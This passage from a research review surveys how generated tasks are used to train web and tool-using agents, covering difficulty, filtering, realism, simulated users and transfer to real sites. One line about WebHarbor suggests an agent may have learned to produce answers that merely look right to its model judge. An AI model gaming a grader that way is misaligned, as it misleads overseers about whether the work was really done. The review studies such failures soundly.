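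The agent being trained was much weaker than Gemini and failed all 32 attempts at roughly 40% of the tasks. The researchers deliberately kept these tasks because they don't affect the training updates and a stronger agent may be able to solve some of them, but the attempts are wasted. Easy tasks wasted even more attempts. By the end of training on Endless Terminals, the agent solved so many tasks every time that it needed seven times the minimum number of attempts to get enough tasks with both successes and failures. The comparison gave every task set the same number of training updates, so it didn't account for these extra attempts. If it had fixed the number of attempts instead, Tmax's advantage would probably have been larger.

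The same tasks helped some models much more than others. Training on Tmax raised the score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 33.6% to 54.3% for a 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 74.2% to 77.4% for a 27-billion-parameter one. The larger model probably gained less because less of the material was new to it, though it also belonged to a newer generation, so size isn't the only difference between the two.

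A generator doesn't have to be stronger than the agent it trains. Qwen 3.5 9B wrote and repaired 3,100 tasks itself, and training on them raised its scores to 62.0% and 27.3%. Ivison and colleagues suggest that creating a problem is often easier than solving it, as with a sudoku.

### Separating hard tasks from impossible ones

Repeated failure is weak evidence that a task is impossible. *Where Groups Split* (2026) calculates that a task with a pass rate of 0.05 gives the same result in all eight attempts about 66% of the time, and that result is almost always failure. It would take about 60 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

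Zhou and colleagues instead require the generator to supply evidence that the task can be done. A "challenger" model first explores the available tools and data, then writes an instruction, a program that tests the result, an example solution, and three failing cases, which are plausible but wrong solutions. For example, if the instruction is to exchange a water bottle for a glass one, the test checks the order in the shop's database. The example solution makes the right exchange, while a failing case might choose the wrong product or charge the wrong card.

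The system runs the solution and three failing cases against the test, and keeps the task only if the solution passes and all three cases fail. A passing solution shows that the goal is reachable, and the failing cases guard against a test that accepts anything. These checks don't set a particular level of difficulty, but they allow the researchers to keep a task that the agent has never solved.

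With Llama-3.1-8B as the challenger, 47.7% of its tasks had a test that would run, 9.5% also had a solution that passed, and 5.2% met every condition. One researcher inspected 50 attempts at online-shopping tasks for each version of the filter. Requiring a working solution removed many impossible tasks, but it increased the number of attempts that passed without doing what the user asked. This happened because a lenient test is more likely to accept whatever solution the model wrote. Adding the failing cases to the filter eliminated these false successes from the sample.

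Many of the remaining tasks were impossible because the instruction left out information that the solution used. "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't identify the order, so the agent can't know which one the test checks for. The example solution passes because the challenger had already chosen an order. A working solution therefore proves that the goal is possible in the environment, but not that the instruction contains enough information.

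The filter can also narrow the range of difficulty. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the accepted tasks had a narrower range of solution lengths than all the generated tasks. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the range stayed about the same, so a stronger challenger can generate harder tasks without the filter removing most of them.

When one 8-billion-parameter model served as both challenger and agent, training on 800 accepted tasks raised its average success rate from 12.0% to 23.5%. Most of the gain came from browsing a set of artificial web pages, where success rose from 16.2% to 44.9%. On airline bookings it rose only from 2.5% to 4.2%. With another method, in which the model wrote tasks without exploring and served as the judge, the average reached 12.9%. Because the two methods differed in exploration, tests and filtering, the experiment doesn't show how much each difference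 contributed.

A set of 800 more carefully prepared calculation tasks worked better still. The researchers wrote the seeds to resemble the test and kept only tasks on which 25% to 50% of the model's solutions agreed. Greater relevance, better answers and more suitable difficulty could all have helped.

### Does practice on easy tasks carry over to hard ones?

Training on tasks of one difficulty greatly improves performance on tasks of another, as long as the environment stays the same. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) divided the tasks in five text-based environments into easy and hard groups of similar size, based on how well Qwen2.5-7B did in eight attempts. The environments were an online shop, a search tool, a crafting game, simulated household chores and a grid world. They then trained two sizes of Qwen with GRPO on different groups. The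 table gives the average score across the five environments on tests that include both easy and hard tasks.

| Training tasks | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 37.4 |
| Easy only | 73.5 | 75.5 |
| Hard only | 74.5 | 78.9 |
| Easy and hard mixed | 76.4 | 78.9 |
| Easy, then hard | 77.4 | 79.1 |
| Hard, then easy | 75.7 | 76.9 |

Training the larger model on only the easy shopping tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. It had apparently scored low largely because it was unfamiliar with the shop, which it could learn about just as well from easy tasks as from hard ones.

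Training on hard tasks worked slightly better on average than training on easy ones, but mostly for the larger model. Hard tasks gave better results in four of the five environments for the larger model and in only two for the smaller one. This fits the learning-signal formula. In the crafting game, where the smaller model learned more from easy tasks, it initially completed just 2.3% of hard ones. If every hard task had that pass rate, eight attempts at a task would include both successes and failures only 17% of the time. The formula is less useful for the online shop and the grid world because they give partial credit, so two failed attempts can receive different rewards.

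Comparing the two orders is the fairest test of sequence, since both agents trained on the same tasks. Training on easy tasks first beat training on hard tasks first in nine of the ten cases, though often by only a point or two. The advantage over a random mixture is less certain because some of the mixture's published scores for the 7-billion-parameter model are inconsistent. Its scores on the household chores are 97.7 for easy tasks, 97.2 for hard ones and 92.0 overall, which can't all be right.

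Transfer to other environments was much weaker. Training in one environment raised scores in the other four by an average of only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one. After training in the grid world, the larger model's shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's reliance on the list of available actions that the grid world provides at every step, a problem that harder tasks would not have fixed.

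### WebGym's tasks and results

WebGym offers the most direct evidence on difficulty for live websites. Bai and colleagues combined ten existing task sets and had GPT-4o write a rubric for each task, grouping the required facts. Tasks with one to three facts count as easy, four to six as medium, and seven or more as hard.

GPT-4o also split some harder tasks into simpler ones. For example, a task about finding a concert by a prize-winning pianist has nine facts in three groups: two about whether the concert qualifies, three about the pianist and four about the concert's details. The system makes a new task from every combination that leaves out at least one group and includes at least one with three or more facts. This gives five new tasks with three to seven facts each. If the original is feasible, the simpler versions should be too, so splitting tasks avoids the problem that AgentSynth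 solves by chaining them. But the ten original sets already held about 281,000 tasks, so splitting added relatively few.

The training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites, and about 80% of the tasks are easy. The test has 1,167 tasks, each on a different site, and the researchers removed every training task on those sites. Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B completed 26.2% of the test tasks. The table gives the highest score each version reached during training. The step limits are for easy, medium and hard tasks, in that order.

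| Training tasks | Ratio of easy to medium to hard | Step limits | Peak success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the subdomains removed | 2 : 5 : 3 | 15, 30, 45 | 31.0% |
| All subdomains, biased to hard tasks | 2 : 5 : 3 | 15, 30, 45 | 34.5% |
| Medium only | 0 : 1 : 0 | 15, 30, 45 | 35.0% |
| Easy only | 1 : 0 : 0 | 15, 30, 45 | 36.9% |
| Uniform sampling | about 25 : 5 : 1 | 15, 30, 45 | 38.2% |
| Uniform sampling, shorter attempts | about 25 : 5 : 1 | 10, 20, 30 | 42.9% |

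A subdomain here is a subject area. "Uniform" means every task was equally likely to come up, so about four fifths of the practice was still on easy tasks.

### What made the WebGym agents better?

The first comparison in the table changes breadth. Removing half of the 24 subdomains at random left 53% of the tasks, with the same mix of difficulties, and lowered the peak score by 3.5 points. Bai and colleagues argue that repetition can't explain the drop, because about 150,000 tasks remained and the agent made only 36,000 attempts. Their argument is convincing for most tasks but not for the hard ones, which received 30% of the attempts. At the ratios above, WebGym has roughly 9,400 hard tasks, and about 5,000 would remain after the removal. The agent would have tried each of those about twice, compared with once in the full set. Breadth probably did help on unfamiliar sites, but some of the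 drop may come from this repetition.

Easy tasks may have had an advantage for reasons other than their difficulty. There were about 25 times as many of them as hard tasks, and they covered many more sites. The agent trained mostly on medium and hard tasks began to get worse after about 36,000 attempts, which Bai and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small set of repeated tasks. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that making more attempts at the same 200 calculation tasks improved performance on those tasks but slightly lowered the test score, while with 800 tasks the test score rose steadily.

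Success-only training also gave easy tasks an advantage, because more of the attempts became training examples. With GRPO, the result might have been different.

The agent trained only on easy tasks also had shorter step limits, never more than 15 steps per attempt, while the agent biased towards hard tasks often had 30 or 45. Shorter limits helped on their own, so they could account for some or all of the 2.4-point difference between these two agents. A fair comparison would use equal numbers of easy and hard tasks from the same sites, with the same step limit.

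Adding some medium and hard tasks to the easy ones raised the peak test score by 1.3 points, or about 15 test tasks. That difference is too small to rely on when it comes from single runs. The researchers repeated only the version biased towards hard tasks, and its two runs were within 0.8 points of each other. Reporting the peak also favors versions whose scores fluctuate more during training. Still, uniform sampling did clearly better than easy tasks alone on the medium test tasks, so the harder training tasks may have helped there.

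Shortening the attempts while keeping the same tasks had the largest effect of any single change, at 4.7 points. Removing the agent's instruction to keep notes between steps lowered performance by 3.0 points, nearly as much as removing half the subdomains. Bai and colleagues suggest that a tight step limit excludes attempts that succeed only after a lot of wandering, so the agent imitates more efficient ones. Shen and colleagues likewise got better results with a limit of 10 steps than with 30. The step limit also changes the pass rate, since an agent that needs 25 steps for a task can complete it with a limit of 30 but not 20.

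## Do generated tasks resemble what people ask for?

Generated requests are usually longer and more complete than real ones, and they cover subjects more evenly. Most of the evidence comes from search systems and coding agents. There seems to be no public comparison of web agents' training tasks with logs of what people ask web agents to do, so how far these differences apply to web agents is partly a matter of judgement.

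### Questions to a university chatbot

The most detailed comparison comes from Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, who studied a chatbot at the Warsaw University of Technology. It answers students' questions by searching the faculty's web pages and documents. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from these sources. Before the chatbot's launch, the researchers also asked students what they had recently needed to know, and collected 322 different questions from 89 students. They compared the two sets on five dimensions:

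| Dimension | Synthetic questions | Authentic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share about the three most common subjects | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Share answered by the three most needed pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Not answerable from one fixed page | 0% | 49% |
| Correct page among the first five results | 0.82–0.90 | 0.53–0.55 |

Students wrote questions such as "Timetable?" and "Session end date?". Class schedules accounted for 27.0% of their questions but only 8.3% of the synthetic ones, while internships came up more than four times as often in Gemini Notebook's questions as in the students'. No suitable page existed for 49% of the authentic questions, because they needed live data or personal information, or were too ambiguous to match to one document. Kucia and Gawlik excluded these questions from their comparison of pages and search results.

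To compare the subjects as a whole, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a subject $i$ has share $p_i$ in one set and $q_i$ in the other, and $m_i$ is the average of the two shares, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 if they have no subject in common. It was 0.203 between the two sets. Random samples of 165 synthetic questions differed from the full synthetic set by only 0.016 on average, so the difference in set size doesn't explain the gap.

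The search scores are harder to interpret, because a system can score fairly well without understanding the questions when many of them ask for the same few pages. A system that always returned the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on the authentic questions, the same as the best of the three real search methods, and 0.233 on the synthetic ones. This baseline has an unfair advantage, because nobody knows which pages are most requested until the questions have arrived. But a web agent that had memorised a few popular routes could benefit from concentrated requests in the same way.

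Testing only with synthetic questions would also have favored a slower search method that was no better on the authentic questions from students. Adding keyword matching to one of the systems raised its score from 0.849 to 0.896 on the synthetic questions but lowered it from 0.545 to 0.527 on the authentic ones, a loss of just three questions. Each search also took about 1.7 times as long.

This study is about evaluating question answering, not training agents, so it doesn't show that an agent trained on synthetic tasks would serve real users worse. The survey may also have made people's questions look shorter than they are, since people put little effort into surveys.

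### Length and missing information

Generated search queries are also longer than real ones. For *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) had six language models write 118,098 queries from combinations of search filters on Autotrader, a British car marketplace. These averaged 17.6 words, while 15,304 queries that people typed into the live site averaged 4.8. Almost half of the real queries had one or two words, such as "electric corsa", compared with 0.9% of the generated ones.

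Having people write the queries closed only part of this gap. Volunteers' queries averaged 9.5 words when they chose what to look for and 15.0 when they worked from a description of a buyer's needs. Human-written tasks for web agents, such as those in Mind2Web, may therefore also be more detailed than real requests.

Shortening a generated query doesn't necessarily make it realistic either. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) worked with the Danish national encyclopedia and had a model rewrite synthetic questions as keyword phrases, but the phrases still used a richer vocabulary than people's own searches. They also tested a search method in which a language model drafts a hypothetical answer and the system looks for articles that resemble it. Compared with ordinary search, this method raised the share of queries for which the system found any source by 32.9 percentage points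 on the synthetic keywords, but by only 14.2 points on real queries.

People probably write more to an agent than to a search box, because they expect it to do more. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, analysed 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent in JetBrains' programming tools. The first message in a session averaged 30.7 words, so figures from search engines may overstate the difference in length between generated tasks and real requests to agents.

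Even long requests can leave out important information. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 real opening requests to coding agents with 1,229 tasks from two common tests. In 88% of the real requests, but only 7% of the test tasks, the writer stated just the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with minor details such as a link. The test tasks come from reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so people wrote both sets.

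Kim and colleagues then had a model rewrite 381 of the test tasks to resemble the real requests. The success rates of seven models fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Missing information mattered more than casual wording, whose effects were small and varied between models. In bug-fixing tasks, for example, stating how the program should behave raised success by about 8 points. But only 5% of real users gave this kind of information or explained why they wanted a feature.

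### Live information and conversations

Many real questions depend on information that changes, which makes them awkward training tasks. Shen and colleagues banned time-dependent tasks, which makes success easier to check but excludes questions like "Session end date?", whose answer depends on the current term. A web agent can look up live information, so it could handle many of these requests if a verifier could check them.

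*SearchArt* (2026) adds some realistic questions of this kind to its training data for search agents. In one example, a user asks whether to replace two 27-inch monitors with a single 32-inch one for programming and occasional gaming, given the products expected that month. The agent has to find current products and weigh the user's preferences. In most synthetic search tasks, the agent instead has to work out a single fact from a chain of obscure clues.

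People also often develop a request over several messages. In the JetBrains data, about half of the sessions had one user message, and a third had three or more. Users in the longer sessions moved between planning, asking questions, changing code and reviewing it. Fixing bugs and adding features made up less than half of their messages, compared with 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding sessions, users correct or redirect the agent in nearly half of turns, while agents ask for clarification in about 3%.

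Slinko and colleagues also split each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into several successive messages. This roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but had no consistent effect on their success rates. The messages still included every requirement from the original task, whereas real users may never supply some of them.

### Comparisons with agent logs

*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison with real agent use. It sorted 76,155 sessions with OpenClaw, an agent that works with files and software tools, into categories and compared their distribution with that of existing tests. The Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real sessions, where 1 means no overlap, was 0.283 for WildClawBench, a test designed for OpenClaw, 0.615 for SWE-bench and 1 for WebArena.

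The result for WebArena is less bad than it looks. All the sessions came from employees of one organisation who mostly used OpenClaw for development work. The categories were things like fixing code and creating files, so a request to find a product on a website doesn't fit any of them. Lv and colleagues warn that a value of 1 doesn't mean the tasks are unrealistic. The study also compares real use with tests, most of which people wrote or curated, rather than with generated training tasks.

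Other studies describe what people use agents for without releasing their requests. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) covers Codex, OpenAI's coding and work agent, and used automatic classifiers to sort the messages so that no researcher had to read them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites a finding that people in knowledge-intensive occupations are the main users of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the messages, but a company could still sort its generated tasks and its users' requests in the same way and publish both sets of percentages.

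Employment statistics are a poor substitute for request logs, because an occupation's share of jobs is weak evidence of its share of requests. A nurse, for example, may spend most of the day on work that nobody would ask a web agent to do. The statistics are still useful for finding occupations that agent tests neglect. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) found that these tests concentrate on different kinds of work from those where most labour and economic value lie.

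### Simulated users

When a task takes several messages, generators often need a model to play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how closely such simulated users resemble people. They used τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer service for an airline and an online shop. Normally a language model plays the customer from a written description of what the customer wants. The researchers had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

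They compared the style of the messages, the way users gave information, how uncertain they sounded, and how they reacted to problems. These are some of the results for people and for GPT-4o in the role of the customer:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

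The simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and other details all at once, while people often waited for the agent to ask. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while the simulators were more likely to politely suggest trying something else.

The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with human users. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with models specially trained to imitate users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models followed the role's instructions poorly. A simulator that makes the agent fail more often is therefore not necessarily more realistic.

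The automatic success check also often disagreed with people's judgments. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Some of the disagreement may come from faults in τ-bench, and a customer can be satisfied without knowing that the agent changed the wrong record.

The participants acted out requests written for them, so the study shows how people pursue a given task but not whether they would have asked for it. Zhou and colleagues also caution that the results may not extend to web tasks. Still, an agent that trains with a simulated user, as Fara-1.5 does, could easily get too little practice at asking users for missing details.

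### The effect of a different mix

Even if every generated task is realistic, the mix of tasks can be wrong. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of searches and 30% of forms. On a test with 80% searches and 20% forms, it scores

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 78\%$$

If its users ask for 40% searches and 60% forms, it succeeds on

$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.6 \times 30\% = 54\%$$

The score falls by 24 percentage points even though the agent's skill hasn't changed. The mix of tasks can also change which agent looks better. A second agent that succeeds on 75% of searches and 60% of forms would score lower than the first on the test (72%) but much higher with these users (66%).

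Lv and colleagues address this by calculating a score weighted by demand, in addition to the ordinary average:

$$S = \sum_c p_c\,s_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of real requests in category $c$ and $s_c$ is the agent's success rate in that category. Anyone who knows the shares for a different group of users can recalculate the score without running the agent again. Reweighting corrects only for differences in how common each category is. If real searches are vaguer than those in the test, the 90% will still be too high.

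### Common requests or even coverage?

A generator can't both match real demand and cover every kind of task equally. Suppose one of ten kinds of request accounts for 55% of demand and the others for 5% each. By the entropy measure described earlier, a task set that matches this demand is as diverse as one with about 5.3 equally common kinds. A set with equal numbers of each kind scores 10, but the most common request makes up only 10% of its tasks, and each rare one gets twice its share of demand.

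The case for matching generated tasks to what people ask for is that improvements on common requests help the most people. If training time is limited, practising forms that almost nobody fills in leaves less time for the ones people use every day. A test that matches current requests also gives the best estimate of how well an agent will serve its current users.

On the other hand, an agent may master a common request quickly, after which more practice adds little. Szot and colleagues found that extra requests for the same apps brought rapidly falling returns, which supports this. Logs are also an incomplete record of what people want, because users soon stop asking for things that an agent can't do. Demand also varies between products. Slinko and colleagues compared their data with three public collections of coding sessions and found a different mix of requests in each, so a training set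 that closely fits one group of users may fit another poorly.

Training and testing don't need the same mix of tasks. Broad coverage seems better for training, with extra tasks for common requests that the agent still gets wrong. Tests should report a score for each category and weight the total by demand. *UI-Mate* (2026) trains a computer-use agent on tasks from real user activity and tasks from a systematic list of each application's functions, and deliberately favors everyday office work. For their test, Lv and colleagues match common categories to their share of real use but guarantee a minimum number of tasks for rare ones.

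### Personas and vague requests

Personas are a popular way to make generated tasks more lifelike. In *ClawGym* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a persona, a few basic operations and one of 43 kinds of situation, and writes a task that combines them. This can suggest needs that a plain prompt would miss. But the personas come from a collection chosen for variety, so they can't show how often people make each request.

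Ventirozos and colleagues tested personas more directly by training small models to turn written car searches into filters. Adding personality traits to the prompt used to generate queries improved accuracy in all four comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. The traits also made the queries 3.4 words longer on average, and adding them to the basic prompt made the queries less like real traffic. The accuracy gain apparently came from more varied wording, although the longer prompts could also have contributed. The researchers tested the models on queries from volunteers, not live traffic.

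Personas can also introduce mistakes. One query specified a car near Doncaster because the invented buyer lived there, though the original search had no location. In a trial of only 50 tasks in the τ-bench study, a persona prompt based on the observed differences made some of a simulator's habits more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

A more direct way to prepare agents for the missing information in real requests is to generate deliberately vague ones. Agents can then practise asking questions or finding the details themselves. However, the generator may remove something essential. Ventirozos and colleagues made their queries more like real traffic by asking for the clipped style of web searches, but this often removed words such as "under" and "within". Without "under", a query for a car at £5,000 no longer shows whether that is the most or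 the least the buyer will pay.

Vague wording and missing information also need different treatment. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces tool names with descriptions of the goal, such as "send the summary to the team" instead of the name of a messaging function. The agent has to work out which tool to use, but it can still complete the task without help. If a flight request has no date, however, the agent has to ask for one, as with the bare booking requests for Fara-1.5, and the simulated user and the verifier must use the same date.

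*GUI-360°* (2025) takes real questions from forums and other sites, many of them as vague as "How to make text bold?", and turns them into specific tasks. The tasks are feasible and cover subjects that people ask about, but they don't give the agent practice with incomplete requests. A generator could add that practice by giving the agent only the original question and keeping the specific version for the verifier and the simulated user.

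## Do agents trained on generated tasks improve on real websites and tools?

Training on generated tasks makes agents better at using real websites, and some of the improvement carries over to sites, software and tools they never practised on. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the tasks and how much from the stronger model that demonstrates or grades them. Hardly any evidence comes from people using these agents for their own purposes.

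### New tasks on familiar sites

An agent has the least to transfer when it does a new task on a site where it has already practised. Awadallah and colleagues tested this on the six artificial websites used to train Fara-1.5, which include an email service and a calendar. A model wrote the training and test tasks separately, and the researchers removed any overlap. The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 completed 71.8% of the test tasks on average, close to the 79.4% of its teacher, GPT-5.4. Fara-7B, which had practised only on the open web, completed 18.8%.

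The same generator produced the training and test tasks, so a high score is the minimum one would hope for. Awadallah and colleagues treat the result mainly as a check that an agent can learn the tasks at all.

*WebHarbor* (2026) used a stricter test and got a less impressive result. Fifty-seven volunteers directed coding agents to build working copies of 153 real websites. For most of the sites, people listed the main functions, a language model turned these into candidate tasks, and people revised them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter agent on 2,288 tasks from 123 of the copies. The test had two new tasks for each of the 153 sites, so about four fifths of the test tasks were on copies the agent had trained on.

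The success rate rose from 29.1% to 30.0% after this training, a gain of about three tasks, when scripts checked the agent's answers and the site's data. When a model judged the same test, the rate rose from 35.5% to 41.5%. The scripts may have rejected some valid solutions, but the agent may also have learned to give answers that look right to a model, because GPT-4.1 supplied the training reward by judging its final answers.

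### From a copy to the live site

To test whether skills learned on copies of websites carry over to the real ones, Awadallah and colleagues copied four sites from the WebVoyager test, namely Allrecipes, Apple, GitHub, and Hugging Face, where people share AI models. The copies had each site's main features and realistic data. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on trajectories from the copies and tested it on the live sites. The comparison model had trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites, which taught it to work with the test software.

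| Live site | Without the copies | With the copies | Fara-1.5, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 87.5% | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| Apple | 68.8% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Hugging Face | 59.5% | 73.0% | 87.4% |
| GitHub | 75.6% | 85.4% | 88.6% |
| All four | 73.4% | 83.4% | 89.8% |

The agent improved on all four sites, even though the real ones had advertisements, delays and somewhat different layouts. The overall gain was roughly 17 tasks.

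However, the agent that practised on the copies also had more training data, so some of the ten points may come from more practice of any kind. A fairer comparison would have given the other agent the same number of extra trajectories from copies of unrelated sites. Fara-1.5, which trained on the full mixture of data, did even better on every site.

### New websites

These are the main results for Fara-1.5 on live websites, with Fara-7B and the teacher for comparison:

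| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench v1.5, outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 34.1% | 24.1% |
| Fara-1.5, 4 billion parameters | 80.8% | 57.3% | 27.4% |
| Fara-1.5, 9 billion | 86.6% | 63.4% | 32.3% |
| Fara-1.5, 27 billion | 89.3% | 72.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4, the teacher | 93.4% | 83.4% | 57.4% |

Microsoft's researchers generated WebTailBench to test Fara-7B and later refreshed it. Its outcome score requires the final result to be correct, while a separate process score gives credit for the right intermediate steps. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 64.5% for process, twice its outcome score, so it often did much of a task correctly without finishing it. The model's 95% confidence intervals are about ±2 points on WebVoyager, ±4 on Online-Mind2Web and ±3 on WebTailBench, so its improvement over Fara-7B is unlikely to be due to chance.

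The new tasks don't account for all of the improvement, though. The system that produced the training trajectories improved from 67% to 83% on Online-Mind2Web between the two projects, so Fara-1.5 had a much better teacher. The starting model also matters a great deal. All three sizes of Fara-1.5 trained on the same data, yet the largest scored 15 points higher than the smallest on Online-Mind2Web. The main results don't include Qwen3.5-9B before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the training added. About 15% of the training examples also came from other material, such as exercises in locating a button on a screenshot.

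Some of the test sites probably appeared in Fara-1.5's training, because its task generator favored popular sites. WebGym and OpenWebVoyager both tested agents on unseen sites and also found gains, though OpenWebVoyager's gain was only four tasks.

*WebHarbor* has a better-controlled comparison. Its agent and an earlier one, OpenWebRL-4B, started from the same fine-tuned model and went through the same kind of reinforcement learning, but OpenWebRL-4B trained on 2,102 WebGym tasks across 704 live sites and *WebHarbor*'s agent on the copies.

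| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebArena, 226 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.2% | 47.0% | 26.1% |
| After practice on live sites | 74.1% | 67.0% | 20.4% |
| After practice on copies | 81.2% | 70.4% | 28.8% |

The WebVoyager result shows transfer to new sites, because the researchers left all 15 of its sites out of training. The training set included copies of most Online-Mind2Web sites, but none of that benchmark's tasks.

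The lead over live practice is less certain on these two tests because the scores for the other two agents come from an earlier report, and live sites change. The scores also leave out tasks that the agent couldn't attempt properly, for instance because of a CAPTCHA. Only 139 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks were valid for all three agents.

The self-hosted WebArena doesn't have these problems. On it, the model trained on copies of websites completed only about six more tasks than the starting model, while the model trained on live sites completed about 13 fewer. This may be because WebHarbor's tasks more often involve logging in and changing data, as many WebArena tasks do, while the live sites mostly offered practice in looking things up.

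### Unfamiliar software

An agent might learn the habits of public websites without becoming any better at other software. Lù and Reddy checked this by running five tests on the 9-billion-parameter agent they had trained on A3-Synth, their 3,000 generated tasks for six WebArena sites:

| Test | What it adds | Before | After | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | New tasks on the same sites | 31.0% | 41.5% | 51.2% |
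| VisualWebArena | Tasks that depend on images | 28.5% | 33.9% | 49.0% |
| WorkArena, level 1 | Business software | 33.3% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| WorkArena++, level 2 | Longer tasks in that software | 2.2% | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| MiniWoB | Simple exercises on single pages | 63.2% | 69.0% | 74.7% |

The largest gain was on WorkArena, which uses ServiceNow, a business platform absent from the training data. Lù and Reddy suggest that the agent learned general skills such as filling in forms, reading tables and moving between pages. This is plausible, since typical WorkArena tasks involve creating a record or filtering a list, and ServiceNow differs from the training sites more in appearance than in the actions it requires. On longer WorkArena++ tasks, the agent went from about four successes to 18 out of 185, so it still failed about 90% of them.

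VisualWebArena is a weaker test of transfer than it seems, because it reuses WebArena's shop and forum. But the gains on WebArena are more convincing than gains on a test written and judged by models, because people wrote WebArena's test tasks and programs check the results.

When Lù and Reddy removed the teacher's written reasoning from the training data but kept the same tasks and actions, the agent's WebArena score fell from 41.5% to 33.6%. The same tasks therefore added 10.5 points with the reasoning and 2.6 without it. Adding more trajectories from the same six sites helped less and less. The agent scored 37.0% with 715 trajectories and 40.2% with 1,430, and the last 892 added only 1.3 points.

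The student model's size also mattered. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on the same data improved by 26.8 points on MiniWoB's simple exercises but only 2.5 points on WorkArena. It may have learned individual actions but not how to combine them to complete longer tasks.

Agents can improve more on software that resembles their training tasks than on less familiar software. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) trained a small agent on generated websites that had passed checks, and compared it with one trained on unchecked sites. The checked sites, together with a more detailed reward, raised scores by 6.2 points on tasks modelled on WebArena, 14.2 points on the simulated store WebShop, and 16.5 points on MiniWoB++. WebShop and MiniWoB++ were more similar in structure to the training tasks. Transfer probably depends on how much the required actions overlap, which is only partly determined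 by whether two programs look alike or serve the same purpose.

### Tools that exist only in training

Agents can practise calling tools without any working software. In *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one language model invent tasks and tools, and another simulate the tools during practice. Their system, SynthAgent, is unrelated to the website-exploration method of the same name.

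For each task, a large Qwen model starts from a persona, outlines how that person would do the job, and describes a set of tools. It then rewrites the task as a vague request and gives the missing details to a simulated user. In one example, the agent must produce a weekly newsletter for an elderly person. It must ask for a voice recording and a photograph, and may transcribe the recording only if it is 90 seconds or shorter.

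A model playing a tool could easily give different answers to the same call. That would confuse training, because two identical actions could receive different rewards. The system therefore saves every call and response for a task and reuses the earlier response when an equivalent call comes up. For an attempt $\tau$, a model calculates the reward

$$R(\tau) = I(\tau)\,\frac{G(\tau)+Q(\tau)}{2}$$

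where $G$ is the share of the task's subgoals that the agent reached and $Q$ is the share of necessary questions that it asked the user. $I$ is 0 if the agent did something forbidden, such as transcribing a recording that is too long, and 1 otherwise.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 15,096 such tasks and about 4,000 math and search problems. They tested it on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL, which tests tool calling in areas such as trading and vehicle control. Both use tools that were not in the training data.

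| Training | τ²-bench, airline | τ²-bench, telecoms | τ²-bench, retail | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.5 | 28.1 |
| Mathematics and search only | 22.0 | 26.1 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| With tool tasks, all details given | 22.0 | 28.9 | 35.3 | 39.1 |
| With tool tasks, details missing | 34.5 | 38.2 | 57.2 | 42.6 |

Adding thousands of invented tool tasks made little difference when the instructions contained every detail. Most of the benefit came from tasks that required the agent to ask a user questions, which supports training on incomplete requests. The gains on τ²-bench are also less surprising given this result, because that test uses a simulated customer too. The full version beat training on mathematics and search alone by 12 to 19 points on the three parts of τ²-bench and by 4.7 points on BFCL.

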